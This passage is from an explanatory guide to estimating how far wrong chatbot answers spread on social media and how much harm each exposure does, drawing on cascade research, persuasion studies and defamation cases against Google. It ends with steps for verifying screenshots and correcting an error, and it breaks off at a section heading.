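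Bigger cascades were barely more viral in this sense than smaller ones. The correlation between size and structural virality was 0.2 for news, 0.04 for petitions and about zero for pictures and videos. Cascades of the same size also took very different shapes, from a single broadcast to many generations of reposts. Goel and colleagues conclude that a post's popularity depends mostly on the size of its largest single broadcast, meaning the most reposts that came directly from any one account.

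### False news spreads further, but perhaps in the same way

Vosoughi and colleagues found that false rumours produced larger retweet cascades than true ones. True rumours rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True rumours also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The people who spread false rumours had fewer followers on average, so large accounts don't explain the difference. After allowing for the original poster's followers, activity and account age, the researchers estimated that users were 70% more likely to retweet a false rumour than a true one.

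These figures describe rumours that had already attracted attention. Vosoughi and colleagues found the cascades by searching for replies that linked to a fact-checking site, so their main sample left out false claims that nobody challenged. One false cascade in 100 reached 1,000 people in this data, against one cascade in 100,000 in Goel and colleagues' data. Most of that thousandfold gap probably comes from how the two teams chose their posts. To test for bias in fact-checkers' choices, Vosoughi and colleagues had three students check another 13,240 cascades that fact-checking organisations had not covered, and the differences between true and false rumours were nearly identical. That supports the comparison between true and false rumours, but those cascades had also been selected, this time by a rumour-detection program. An assessor who applied the top 1% figure to every shared wrong answer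 would greatly overestimate *A*.

The 70% figure is just as easy to misuse. It compares false rumours with true ones, but estimating harm requires the number of people who see a wrong AI answer, regardless of how many would have seen a correct one. Many wrong answers are also neither novel nor disgusting.

Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false rumours spread more deeply and with higher structural virality than true ones, which could suggest that they spread by a different mechanism. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the same data, comparing false cascades with true cascades of the same size. Bigger cascades tend to be deeper and broader whatever they are about, so a difference in size can otherwise look like a difference in structure. Once they matched for size, the structural differences almost vanished.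 The differences between videos, pictures, news and petitions in Goel and colleagues' data remained after the same matching, so the method doesn't remove every structural difference.

False rumours still had larger cascades. Juul and Ugander explain this by arguing that false and true news spread by similar mechanisms, but each person who sees false news is more likely to pass it on. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) studied individual retweets instead of whole cascades and found that falsehood was associated with more retweets even after allowing for cascade size, especially further from the original post. This complicates Juul and Ugander's explanation a little, but their simpler account is good enough for estimating *A*. An assessor needs a reasonable value for how readily people repost false content, but not a special model for it.

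### The branching estimate

Suppose each person who shares a post leads, on average, to *R* new people sharing it. One original sharer then leads to *R* others, who lead to *R*² more, and so on. The expected number of sharers, including the first, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

This is the same sum as the one for errors copied into sources, and it also holds only when *R* is below 1, but here *R* counts people who share the error rather than new wrong answers from a model. The expected total is 2 sharers when *R* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 20 when it is 0.95, so a small mistake in estimating *R* changes the total a great deal when *R* is close to 1.

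The *R* of real posts seems to stay well below 1. An average cascade of 1.3 posts implies an *R* of about 0.23. Goel and colleagues also simulated about 100 billion cascades on artificial networks of 25 million accounts. The simulation that best matched their Twitter data had an *R* of about 0.5, on a network where a few accounts had enormous followings. It produced roughly the right number of hits, although real cascades varied more in shape. When the simulated accounts all had similar numbers of followers and every post was equally infectious, cascades clustered around the average size and none grew very large.

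The formula for harm needs exposures, and most people who see a post never share it. Let *F* be the number of people who see the first post, *q* the fraction of viewers who repost it and *v* the average number of people who see each repost. The first viewers make *F* × *q* reposts, which bring *F* × *q* × *v* new exposures. Since each repost leads to *q* × *v* further reposts, *q* × *v* is simply *R*. Each round therefore has *R* times as many exposures as the one before, and the total is:

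A = F ÷ (1 − R)

In the parking-permit example, *A* was 400, which would follow if 200 people saw the average first post and *R* was 0.5. The table shows how *A* changes with both numbers.

| People who see the first post (F) | A if R = 0.23 | A if R = 0.5 | A if R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 260 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 20,000 | 26,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 2.6 million | 4 million | 20 million |

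Raising *R* from 0.5 to 0.9, which is about as contagious as posts ever get, multiplies the audience by five. Replacing an ordinary account with a very large one multiplies it by thousands, so even a small chance of starting with a very large account can change the average. If *R* is 0.5 and one shared answer in 10,000 starts with an account that shows it to a million people, that answer gets two million exposures. This raises the mean across all 10,000 shared answers from 400 to about 600.

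In Twitter data from 2015, how often a tweet was shared depended heavily on the account that posted it. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, studied 852 million tweets with links to 100 popular English-language sites. They collected full account information only for the accounts with the most followers or the most retweets. The 183 million tweets from these accounts made up 21% of the total but received 72% of the retweets, an average of 7.1 each, compared with 0.76 for the remaining tweets. Part of that gap exists because the researchers chose some of the accounts for being retweeted often.

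The simple formula, 1 ÷ (1 − *R*), underestimates the size of the cascades in the same study. The average cascade had about three posts, and simulations reproduced this with *R* between 0.2 and 0.3, but the formula gives only 1.25 to 1.43 for those values. This is probably because accounts with many followers start more than their share of cascades, so the first round is much larger than *R* implies. Using *F* for the first audience and keeping *R* for later rounds mostly avoids the problem.

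*R* also changes as a post spreads. Liang (2021) reports in *Decreasing social contagion effects in diffusion cascades* that people influence each other's retweeting less at greater depths in a chain of retweets, so a value measured in the first hour may be too high for later rounds. *R* can instead rise. In simulations by Sharma and Singh (2026), in *Emergence of Phase Transitions in Complex Contagions*, spread starts slowly and can suddenly accelerate when a user's decision to join in depends partly on how many of their contacts have done so and on how popular the item already is. Nobody has shown that AI errors spread this way, but displaying like or view counts could have this effect on any post.

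### Copies and recommended feeds

One error can also spread in many cascades, because a platform gives a screenshot a new count each time somebody uploads it again. *Do Cascades Recur?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2016) grouped near-identical copies of popular images on Facebook. Most were pictures with text on them, which makes them a good comparison for screenshots. The 76,301 groups contained 105 million copies, an average of 1,379 per group, and people reshared those copies 5.2 billion times in 2014. That is about 49 reshares per copy but nearly 68,000 per group, so the count on one copy would usually leave out almost all of the reshares.

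Of these popular images, 59% had at least one later burst of sharing, typically about a month after the first. The researchers started from the 200,000 most reshared images uploaded in one month, so the figures don't apply to the average screenshot. An audience count taken after a week is still likely to be too low for popular images.

*A* should cover all copies that descend from one answer. An assessor can instead count each new upload as another shared instance, which raises *s*, but *A* must then cover only the cascade from a single upload. Mixing the two methods counts the same readers twice.

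The bigger problem is that most of this research describes Twitter and Facebook before 2018, when people mainly saw what the accounts they followed had posted or shared. Today's large platforms also recommend posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and on some platforms these recommendations fill most of the feed. A screenshot can therefore reach a huge audience with hardly any reposts, and a post from a large account can reach only a fraction of its followers.

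Researchers outside the companies can't easily repeat Goel and colleagues' work on current platforms. X, Mastodon, Bluesky and Threads typically credit every repost to the original poster, according to *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024). If Chen sees Ana's post through Ben's repost and reposts it, the data show Chen reposting directly from Ana. Every cascade then looks like a single broadcast. Researchers can try to guess the real paths, but their methods rest on many assumptions, and the errors tend to grow with the size of the cascade.

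The branching estimate still works with recommended feeds if *F* and *v* come from view counts instead of follower counts. *R* then includes any extra views the platform adds when people react to a post, so it can change overnight when the company adjusts its recommendations. Rates such as one cascade in 4,000 reaching 100 posts are best treated as past measurements that may no longer hold. Audiences are probably still very unequal, which is consistent with Grok's reposts on X in 2025, which had a median of zero and an average of nearly four.

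### Why the mean matters more than the typical post

Because audiences are so unequal, the choice between the median and the mean audience per post can change an estimate more than anything else in it. The formula should use the mean, because only the mean gives the total audience when multiplied by the number of posts.

When an assessor knows only the median, a lognormal distribution is a convenient way to see how large the gap might be. In this distribution, the logarithm of the audience follows a bell curve, and a number called sigma (σ) sets how spread out the curve is. The mean is then:

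mean = median × e^(σ² ÷ 2)

Grok's replies have a median of 44 impressions. If σ is 2.5, the mean is 44 × 22.8, or about 1,000. This σ is invented, and the mean depends heavily on it. The mean would be about 325 if σ were 2, and nearly 4,000 if σ were 3. The next table shows how the audience divides when σ is 2.5.

| Group of posts | Views each post gets, at least | Share of all views |
|---|---|---|
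| Top half | 44 | 99% |
| Top 10% | 1,080 | 89% |
| Top 1% | 14,800 | 57% |
| Top 0.1% | 99,700 | 28% |

Only about one post in ten gets more views than the mean. An assessor who finds that a handful of shared errors each had a few dozen views has therefore learned very little about *A*. Even a random sample of 100 posts has a 37% chance of containing none of the most-viewed 1%, which get more than half of all views.

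Suppose the parking-permit chatbot posted every answer publicly. In that example, three-quarters of further exposures survive correction, and each of those does an expected 15 pence of harm. An audience of 44 would add £4.95 to the direct user's expected loss of £1.50, and a mean audience of 1,000 would add about £112. The £112 is probably too high, because a post that reaches 100,000 people will reach many who live nowhere near the council that issues the permits, so the expected harm per exposure may need to be lower for the largest audiences.

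Real audiences can be even more unequal than a lognormal distribution suggests. In *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2021) fitted power laws to the most popular items in several datasets. In a power law, the number of items with popularity *x* is proportional to *x* raised to the power −α, so a lower α means a larger share of very popular items. If α is 2 or less, the mean is infinite in theory. In practice the number of users limits it, but the average keeps rising as larger samples include bigger hits. They estimated α at 1.916 for Twitter hashtags and 2.044 for posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter.

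The mean is very hard to estimate when α is this close to 2. For Weibo posts with a popularity of at least 45, where the fit begins, an α of 2.044 implies a mean of about 1,070, while an α of 2.1 implies 495. With data like these, it is more honest to give a range for *A* and to state the largest audience the calculation allows, since that limit may determine the result.

Comparing two kinds of content by their typical audience can even put them in the wrong order. In *Conspiracy vs science* (2020), a study of online discussions, more than 24% of conspiracy posts grew into discussions of more than 10 posts and comments, against fewer than 9% of science posts. But about one science post in 400 grew into a discussion of more than 1,000, compared with one conspiracy post in 3,000. These large discussions alone add at least 2.6 posts and comments to the average for science posts, but may add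 as little as 0.35 to the average for conspiracy posts. An assessor who compares two types of error by their usual audience could make the same mistake.

### What an assessor can predict before anyone posts

Knowing in advance which errors will spread would be useful. Martin and colleagues tested how well spread can be predicted on Twitter. They trained models on the first three weeks of their 2015 Twitter data and used them to predict cascade sizes in the last week, using only information available before each tweet was posted. They scored the predictions by R² (unrelated to the *R* of the branching estimate), which is the share of the variation in size that a model explains. A perfect forecast scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0.

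Models using only the link's topic, its website, the time of posting and the link's past success explained less than 5% of the variation in how far tweets spread. Adding basic facts about the account, such as its number of followers, raised this to nearly 20%. Adding the account's average past retweets raised it to 42%, or 48% for accounts with full information. Further details about the tweet or the account barely helped after that, and even the best models left more than half the variation unexplained.

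An assessor working before release has less useful information than those models had. The assessor doesn't know who will post the error, only what it will be, and that kind of information helped least. A public reply bot is an exception, because the bot's own account posts the error and has a record of past audiences.

More data might improve the forecasts, but simulations by Martin and colleagues give good reason to expect a limit. Even when the forecaster knew exactly who posted first and how infectious each post was, chance still caused errors. The best possible score was 0.93 at realistic values of *R* if every post was equally infectious, but it fell to 0.60 when infectiousness varied by just 15% around an average of 0.2. In a separate test with *R* at 0.3, where the forecaster had only an estimate of *R*, increasing the error in that estimate from 20% to 30% cut the score from 0.8 to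 below 0.6.

Some studies report much better results, usually on an easier task. Zhou and colleagues cite one in which a model was 84% accurate at sorting items by popularity but performed poorly at predicting the actual number. High accuracy is also easy to achieve when few posts spread widely. Fewer than 3% of the cascades in Martin and colleagues' data had ten or more retweets, so a forecaster who always predicted fewer than ten would be right more than 97% of the time but would miss every cascade that reached ten. Forecasts improve once a post has started to spread, but by then people have already seen the error.

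R² has a weakness too, because a few enormous cascades can dominate the score. A model that forecasts single posts poorly can still forecast groups of posts well. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter model with an R² of only 0.34 for individual cascades but 0.98 for average cascade sizes. Car insurers similarly set prices using average losses across groups of drivers, without knowing who will crash.

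An assessor can therefore forecast a distribution of audience sizes for a class of errors, but not the audience for any one error. In the original parking-permit example, users share 20 of the 2,000 wrong answers. If their audiences followed the lognormal distribution with a mean of 1,000, the expected total would be about 20,000 exposures. There would be an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 posts passed 14,800 views, and a 2% chance that at least one passed 99,700. The total would be well below 20,000 in most months and occasionally far above it.

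Those percentages assume that the 20 posts succeed or fail independently. A news story about the mistake could draw readers to all of them at once, which would make a very large total more likely than calculated. An estimate made before release is therefore more useful if it records the chance of a very large audience as well as the mean, and the kind of account that would have to post the error to reach that many people.

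## What harm each exposure does

A wrong answer seen by only a few dozen people can badly damage a small company if those people are its customers, while one with a million views may not harm its readers at all. Estimating total harm therefore requires the harm per person as well as the audience size. The formula for total harm splits the harm per person into *d*, for each direct user, and *e*, for each further exposure.

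An AI error can do harm in three main ways. Readers may act on it, for example by renewing a parking permit late. It may harm a person or company it names by changing what readers think of them. It may harm a whole group by starting a panic, moving a market or weakening trust in something people rely on. A person the error names may never see the answer, so *d* and *e* have to include harm to anyone that results from a reader believing the error.

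| Who suffers | Example | How the harm grows with the audience |
|---|---|---|
| The reader | A late permit renewal | Roughly in line with the number of readers the error applies to |
| A person or company in the answer | A false accusation of fraud | With the number of readers who deal with them, or who might threaten them |
| A group | Panic buying of fuel | Very little up to some threshold, then quickly |

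### From exposure to loss

A reader loses money only if several things happen in turn. The error has to apply to them, they have to believe it, and they have to act on it. The expected harm per exposure is then:

e = g × b × m × L

*g* is the fraction of viewers the error applies to, *b* is the fraction of those viewers who come to believe it because they saw it, *m* is the fraction of these new believers who act on it, and *L* is the loss when they do. The same calculation with values for direct users gives *d*. The values below are one set that gives the £1.50 and 15 pence in the parking-permit example.

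| | Direct user | Further viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Error applies to them (g) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Come to believe it (b) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Act on it (m) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loss (L) | £30 | £30 |
| Expected harm | £1.50 | £0.15 |

Both *b* and *m* measure changes. Someone who already had the wrong date in mind doesn't count towards *b*, and someone who would have renewed late anyway doesn't count towards *m*.

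Splitting the chain also makes it easier to measure, because an experiment can test only permit holders and *g* can be found separately. Suppose 5% of permit holders normally renew late and the error raises this to 10%. An experiment on permit holders would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. An experiment on the general audience, where only one person in ten has a permit, would need about 4,700 in each group.

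### Vaccine stories on Facebook

The best model for this kind of estimate is a study of vaccine stories by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, published in *Science* in May 2024. They estimated how much Facebook posts had put Americans off COVID-19 vaccines, treating impact as persuasion combined with exposure.

To measure persuasion, the researchers ran randomised experiments with 18,725 people in total. They showed people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), a separate group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility, and the researchers used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that were widely viewed in the first three months of 2021.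 They then combined each prediction with Facebook's count of how many users had viewed the link.

False claims were the most persuasive, lowering vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points when people saw them, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. But links that fact-checkers flagged as misinformation got only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. Spread across about 233 million US users, the flagged links lowered intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged links that cast doubt on vaccines lowered them by 2.28 points, or 46 times as much.

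The flagged links got 0.037 views per user, and multiplying that by 1.5 gives 0.056 points, which is close to the smaller figure. The other links did 46 times as much damage in total but less per view, so they must have had more than 46 times as many views, which means at least 400 million.

One Chicago Tribune headline accounted for 54.9 million of those views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. It began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline probably never opened the article.

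VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* explains that the best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it implied that vaccines were dangerous. An assessor who checks only for false statements would miss an AI summary that misled people by implication, so it is worth also asking what readers will conclude from an answer.

The lesson about exposure probably applies beyond vaccines. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that, across digital content, exposure usually varies far more than persuasiveness per exposure. An error that is three times as convincing as another but gets a hundredth of the views does less harm, if both lead to similar losses. Vaccine headlines all bear on the same decision, so *L* barely varies between them. But among AI errors, *L* can range from a few pence to a life, and a difference that large can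 easily outweigh a difference in audience size.

The method also assumes that effects add up, so that ten discouraging headlines do ten times the damage of one. Repetition can make a claim seem truer, but effects on attitudes also fade quickly, so the real total could be higher or lower. Survey participants also read more carefully than people scrolling through a feed. The flagged links may have had few views partly because Facebook showed them to fewer people after fact-checkers flagged them. In that case, the 46-fold gap partly reflects how moderation worked in 2021, and unmoderated falsehoods could do relatively more harm.

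### Intentions are not actions

Allen and colleagues measured whether people intended to get vaccinated, but the harm depends on whether they did. A drop of 2.28 percentage points among 233 million people means about 5.3 million fewer people intending to get vaccinated. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated without the discouraging content. These figures imply that up to about 57% of the lost intentions led to a missed vaccination.

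This is the weakest step in the study. Most American adults couldn't yet book a vaccination in early 2021, so they had weeks or months to change their minds. If only one lost intention in ten led to a missed vaccination, the total would be about 530,000. The comparison between flagged and unflagged links is much more reliable, because the conversion rate cancels out if it is the same for both.

Treating changes in attitude as changed votes would greatly overestimate a chatbot's effect. In political experiments, supporters of Kamala Harris who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him on average, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points the other way, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The effects had weakened a month later, and the conversations rarely changed how people planned to vote.

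People have little reason to resist a wrong date, unlike a political argument, because they have no loyalty to a renewal deadline. For errors like this, *m* could be high. Where they exist, records of behaviour are better evidence than either kind of survey. In the parking-permit example, the formula predicts 100 extra late renewals among direct users and 30 among later viewers. Suppose the council has 26,000 permit holders and its late renewals rise from 2.0% to 2.6%, while those in neighbouring councils rise from 2.0% to 2.1%. The extra half a percentage point is 130 late renewals, which would match the predicted total.

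### Do people believe a screenshot?

People who ask a chatbot a question see an answer written for them and can ask for more detail, while someone who sees a screenshot gets only the words. If the conversation itself makes an answer more convincing, *b* should be higher for direct users.

In 2026, Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* tested part of this idea on 477 people. The researchers told participants they were trying out a new health assistant, which then gave them false information. Some got a highly conversational version and others a plainer one. Each participant also saw either no checking option, a small warning icon, a button they could press to check the answer, or a button they had to press before continuing.

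People trusted the more conversational assistant more, even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Liao and Sundar think this happened because its manner made people less likely to see it as a machine that lacks human judgement. The warning icon alone didn't reduce trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button to check. When pressing it was optional, nearly half did, and some of them may already have been more sceptical. People who see the answer in a screenshot can't press the button.

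Both versions in that experiment were chatbots that people used directly, so the result doesn't show how much less a screenshot would persuade them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) makes a closer comparison, between people who discussed a political issue with a model and people who read a 200-word message it had written. Conversation changed opinions more than the message did, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. Those models were trying to persuade, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so a one-line answer about a deadline probably gains less from the conversation around it.

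The way the text appears may matter too. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people, who only watched, read or listened. In the second, people were worse at telling accurate information from partly inaccurate information when a chatbot appeared to type it out than when they read it as an encyclopedia entry. The first found no statistically significant difference between these two formats. Showing a brand name such as ChatGPT or Wikipedia made no difference in the experiment that tested it.

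A November 2026 experiment by Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, comes closest to testing screenshots. They showed 405 people in Poland static images of the same four health texts, presented as a ChatGPT conversation, an online article or a forum post. Two of the texts were false. One promoted urine therapy, and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Participants rated each text's credibility from 1 to 5.

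| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

A picture of a chatbot's answer made false claims more believable than an article did, even though nobody in the experiment had talked to the chatbot. The forum post was the most convincing format, perhaps because its author's username suggested medical expertise. If people copy a chatbot's answer without saying where it came from, the copy may therefore be more convincing than a screenshot. Most participants were women, many were students, and four texts are too few to generalise from. The researchers also excluded 49 people who couldn't correctly say which format they had seen, and an ordinary audience includes many such people.

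None of these experiments compares people who asked a question with strangers who saw the same answer as a screenshot. Direct users are plausibly 1 to 1.5 times as likely as later viewers to believe it. At the upper end, *b* for later viewers of the parking-permit error would be 0.33 instead of 0.5, and *e* would fall from 15 pence to 10, a small change compared with the tenfold difference in *g*. Direct users usually suffer more because they need the answer, and the assessor can often estimate that need from the question. Viewers don't necessarily discount an answer that visibly comes from a chatbot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

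Viewers can usually tell from a post that makes fun of an error that the answer is wrong, so few should come to believe it, although some will miss the joke. The most absurd answers may well get the largest audiences but mislead the smallest share of them. If 300 of the 400 exposures in the parking-permit example came from mocking posts that misled nobody, the average *e* would fall by three-quarters, to just under 4 pence. An assessor who can see the posts should separate those that repeat the error from those that ridicule it before adding up their views.

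### The case for small effects

Some researchers think people greatly exaggerate the harm of online misinformation. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* and concluded that most people see little false or extremist content. A small minority see a lot of it, and they often go looking for it.

They particularly object to large view counts reported with nothing to compare them to. Before the 2016 US election, posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook, but made up only 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian influence accounts, and later research found no link between seeing those accounts and changes in attitudes or behaviour.

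Concentration matters for *e* because a repeated exposure may add little. Suppose an error gets a million exposures among 100,000 people, and 1% of them account for 70% of the views. Those 1,000 people see it an average of 700 times each, while the others see it about three times. If only the first view changes anyone's mind, multiplying *e* by the million exposures overstates the harm tenfold, and it is better to multiply by reach, which is 100,000. The most devoted viewers may also have believed the claim already, in which case their *b* is close to zero.

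Budak and colleagues also warn against using shares and likes to measure what people see. In one US study they cite, fake news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links publicly shared at least 100 times, but 2.5% of clicks in representative data. A collection of widely shared AI errors would probably be just as unrepresentative of the errors people encounter.

The review has critics. Berger (2024), who studies extremism, pointed out that it refutes three very specific claims, about average exposure, algorithms and broad social effects. False content can still do harm in other ways. Scientific American describes a vigorous dispute among researchers and cites a commentary in *Nature* that called misinformation an even bigger threat to democracy than people think. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe, and *Misinformed about misinformation* notes that researchers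 have few chances to study these harms in the Global South, partly because platforms are sharing less data. Budak and colleagues agree that effects may be larger there.

Their argument is stronger for opinions than for practical facts. A voter hears about a candidate from hundreds of sources, so one false post competes with many other reports. Someone who asks when a permit expires may get one answer and never check it, and a wrong answer does just as much harm even if it is a tiny part of what they read that day. People can also get a wrong answer from a chatbot or search summary without seeking out false content. The finding about small, motivated groups therefore applies more to the secondary audience on social media than to direct users.

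The vaccine study and the review, both of which Watts worked on, are also consistent with each other, although they can seem to conflict. Flagged misinformation was rare on Facebook, as one would expect from the review, and most of the estimated harm came from misleading stories that ordinary users saw.

### What an average can hide

A false claim can seriously harm a few people even if its average effect is small. Suppose a million people see the false claim that most people with high blood pressure need no medication. If one in ten of them takes blood pressure tablets, and one in 100 of those stops, then 1,000 people stop their treatment, and some may have a stroke or a heart attack as a result. But a survey of 1,000 random viewers would find only one of these people on average, so researchers would probably conclude that the claim had no effect.

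A survey of 1,000 people who take the tablets would find ten on average. When an error could seriously hurt an identifiable group, it is better to estimate *g*, *b*, *m* and *L* separately for that group and add the result to the harm for everyone else. The people most at risk are also more likely to be direct users, because most people who ask a chatbot whether they can stop their tablets are taking them.

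Budak and colleagues similarly want platforms to measure exposure among the heaviest consumers of false and extremist content, because they think the risk of real-world harm is greatest in that group. An average across all users barely reflects a group that small.

### Harm to the people an error names

A false accusation does harm when it reaches readers who can hurt the person or company it names. In late 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. According to the company's lawsuit, former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a case with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the government had never sued the company.

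Those customers were direct users, so the error could have done this damage even if nobody had shared a screenshot of it. Wolf River claimed more than $24 million in a letter, according to *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026). If a typical contract was worth $40,000 (an invented figure), 600 lost customers would account for $24 million. The harm would barely increase if thousands of people with no interest in solar panels also saw the error, or if a customer who had already cancelled saw it again.

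The case also involves measurable losses, which is unusual and, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), makes it considerably stronger. In January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court.

Almost any reader can harm someone accused of a serious crime. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over answers from its first chatbot, Bard, that allegedly accused him of sexual assault and gave arguments for executing him. A Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026 but hasn't decided whether Starbuck's claims are true (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). If one reader in a million would send a threat over accusations like these, the chance of at least one threat is 0.1% with an audience of 1,000 and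 63% with an audience of a million. A huge audience therefore matters even though nearly everyone in it does nothing. The man whom people wrongly identified as Charlie Kirk's killer faced this kind of risk.

Errors about named people can also last a long time. James Keene, whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that Google's AI Overviews contained a false claim in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence, and still contained false claims about him in September 2026, long after he had complained. He hasn't yet proved the allegations, but a federal judge in Illinois let part of his case go ahead that month, and he filed an amended complaint on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

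On 12 June 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishers to fraud and subscription traps, as Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. Google said it would appeal, so the ruling wasn't final. The publishers had sent a formal legal warning, but a search on 10 February 2026 still produced a similar answer, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Google had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges disagreed and found that nothing in the answer suggested it was unreliable.

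Court cases are a poor guide to the average harm of such errors, because people rarely sue over answers that didn't harm them. They are more useful for finding out which readers did the damage and how.

### Panic, markets and trust

Harm to a group can depend on how many people react at once, so no single value of *e* will fit every audience size. Suppose a chatbot wrongly says that a region is about to run out of fuel. Local filling stations normally serve 40,000 drivers a day and can serve 50,000. If one viewer in 20 goes to fill up early, 100,000 viewers add 5,000 drivers, and everyone still gets fuel. With 300,000 viewers, 5,000 drivers find the pumps empty. With 400,000 viewers, 10,000 do, and the number grows if other drivers see the queues and join them.

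Using the mean audience can then hide the harm completely. If the error has a 1% chance of reaching 300,000 people and otherwise reaches nobody, its mean audience is 3,000, far too few to cause a shortage. But the expected number of drivers without fuel is 1% of 5,000, or 50. An assessor should estimate the harm at several audience sizes and weight each estimate by the probability of that audience size.

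Market losses are harder to attribute. In February 2023 Google advertised Bard with an answer that said the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken one in 2004. On 8 February, the day Reuters reported the mistake, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value.

Hardly anyone lost money by believing the claim about the telescope. Investors may have taken the mistake as a sign that Google was falling behind, but they had other reasons to think so. Microsoft had presented a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot on the 7th, and Google's own AI event on the 8th disappointed many viewers. An event study, the usual way to isolate the effect of news on a share price, subtracts the movement expected from changes in the wider market. It can't separate the effects of two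 pieces of news about the same company on the same day.

Even if the error did cause the $100 billion loss, that figure wouldn't measure the harm. A lower share price hurts people who sell but helps people who buy, and part of the fall may have corrected a price that was too high. If ten million people saw the answer, dividing the loss among them would give $10,000 per exposure, which would be useless for estimating the harm of any other error about a telescope.

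Lost trust is probably the most common harm to a group and the hardest to measure. Budak and colleagues accept that false content could lower public trust just by being available, especially when people overestimate how much of it there is. Americans think 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. People who distrust everything also reject true information. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero cite a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, which found that this mistake is already more common than believing false information.

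For the 2024 ballot deadlines, it would have been useful to survey people on whether they thought Harris could lawfully stand, with separate results for those who had seen the false list. A randomised experiment would have been better, because people who had seen the list may already have been more suspicious. A loss of trust in Grok would be harder to count as harm, since people had good reason to trust it less on election deadlines.

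## Tracking and correcting an error that is spreading

Once somebody reports an error, an assessor no longer has to guess every number in the formula. The company's logs can show how often the model has given the answer, and public posts show some of how far it has travelled. The work has eight parts:

1. Confirm that the reported answer is real.
2. Reproduce it in the same product.
3. Count the instances in the logs.
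4. Find public copies.
5. Forecast how much further the copies will spread.
6. Correct the model.
7. Correct the public record.
8. Revise the estimate.

This order isn't a timetable. A team that has reproduced an error can start fixing the model at once, while colleagues are still counting.

### Checking a screenshot

A screenshot alone is weak evidence that a chatbot gave a particular answer, because anyone can edit the text of a web page in their browser before capturing it, and image generators can now produce convincing text. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the British fact-checking charity checks, though that figure covers far more than chatbot screenshots.

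A cropped screenshot can make a genuine answer misleading. If a user asks for a false news report as part of a short story and then crops out the request, the model did write the words, but it made no error. Cropping can also remove a disclaimer or a later message in which the model corrected itself. It helps to ask whoever reported the error for a link to the whole conversation, the date and the product name.

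The company can also search its logs for an unusual phrase from the screenshot. A match shows that the model produced those words, and the rest of the conversation shows why. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because the user may have deleted the chat, the logs may not go back far enough, or the answer may have come from another company's product built on the same model.

Asking a chatbot whether the picture is genuine is a bad idea. When Full Fact (2026) tested chatbots on false claims and fake images, Grok and ChatGPT both said that a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant was real. Gemini 3.1 Pro described real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated.

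If the screenshot is a forgery, *n* is zero and no change to the model will help. But people who believe it can still suffer the same harm, so the company may want to correct the public record.

### Reproducing the error and counting it

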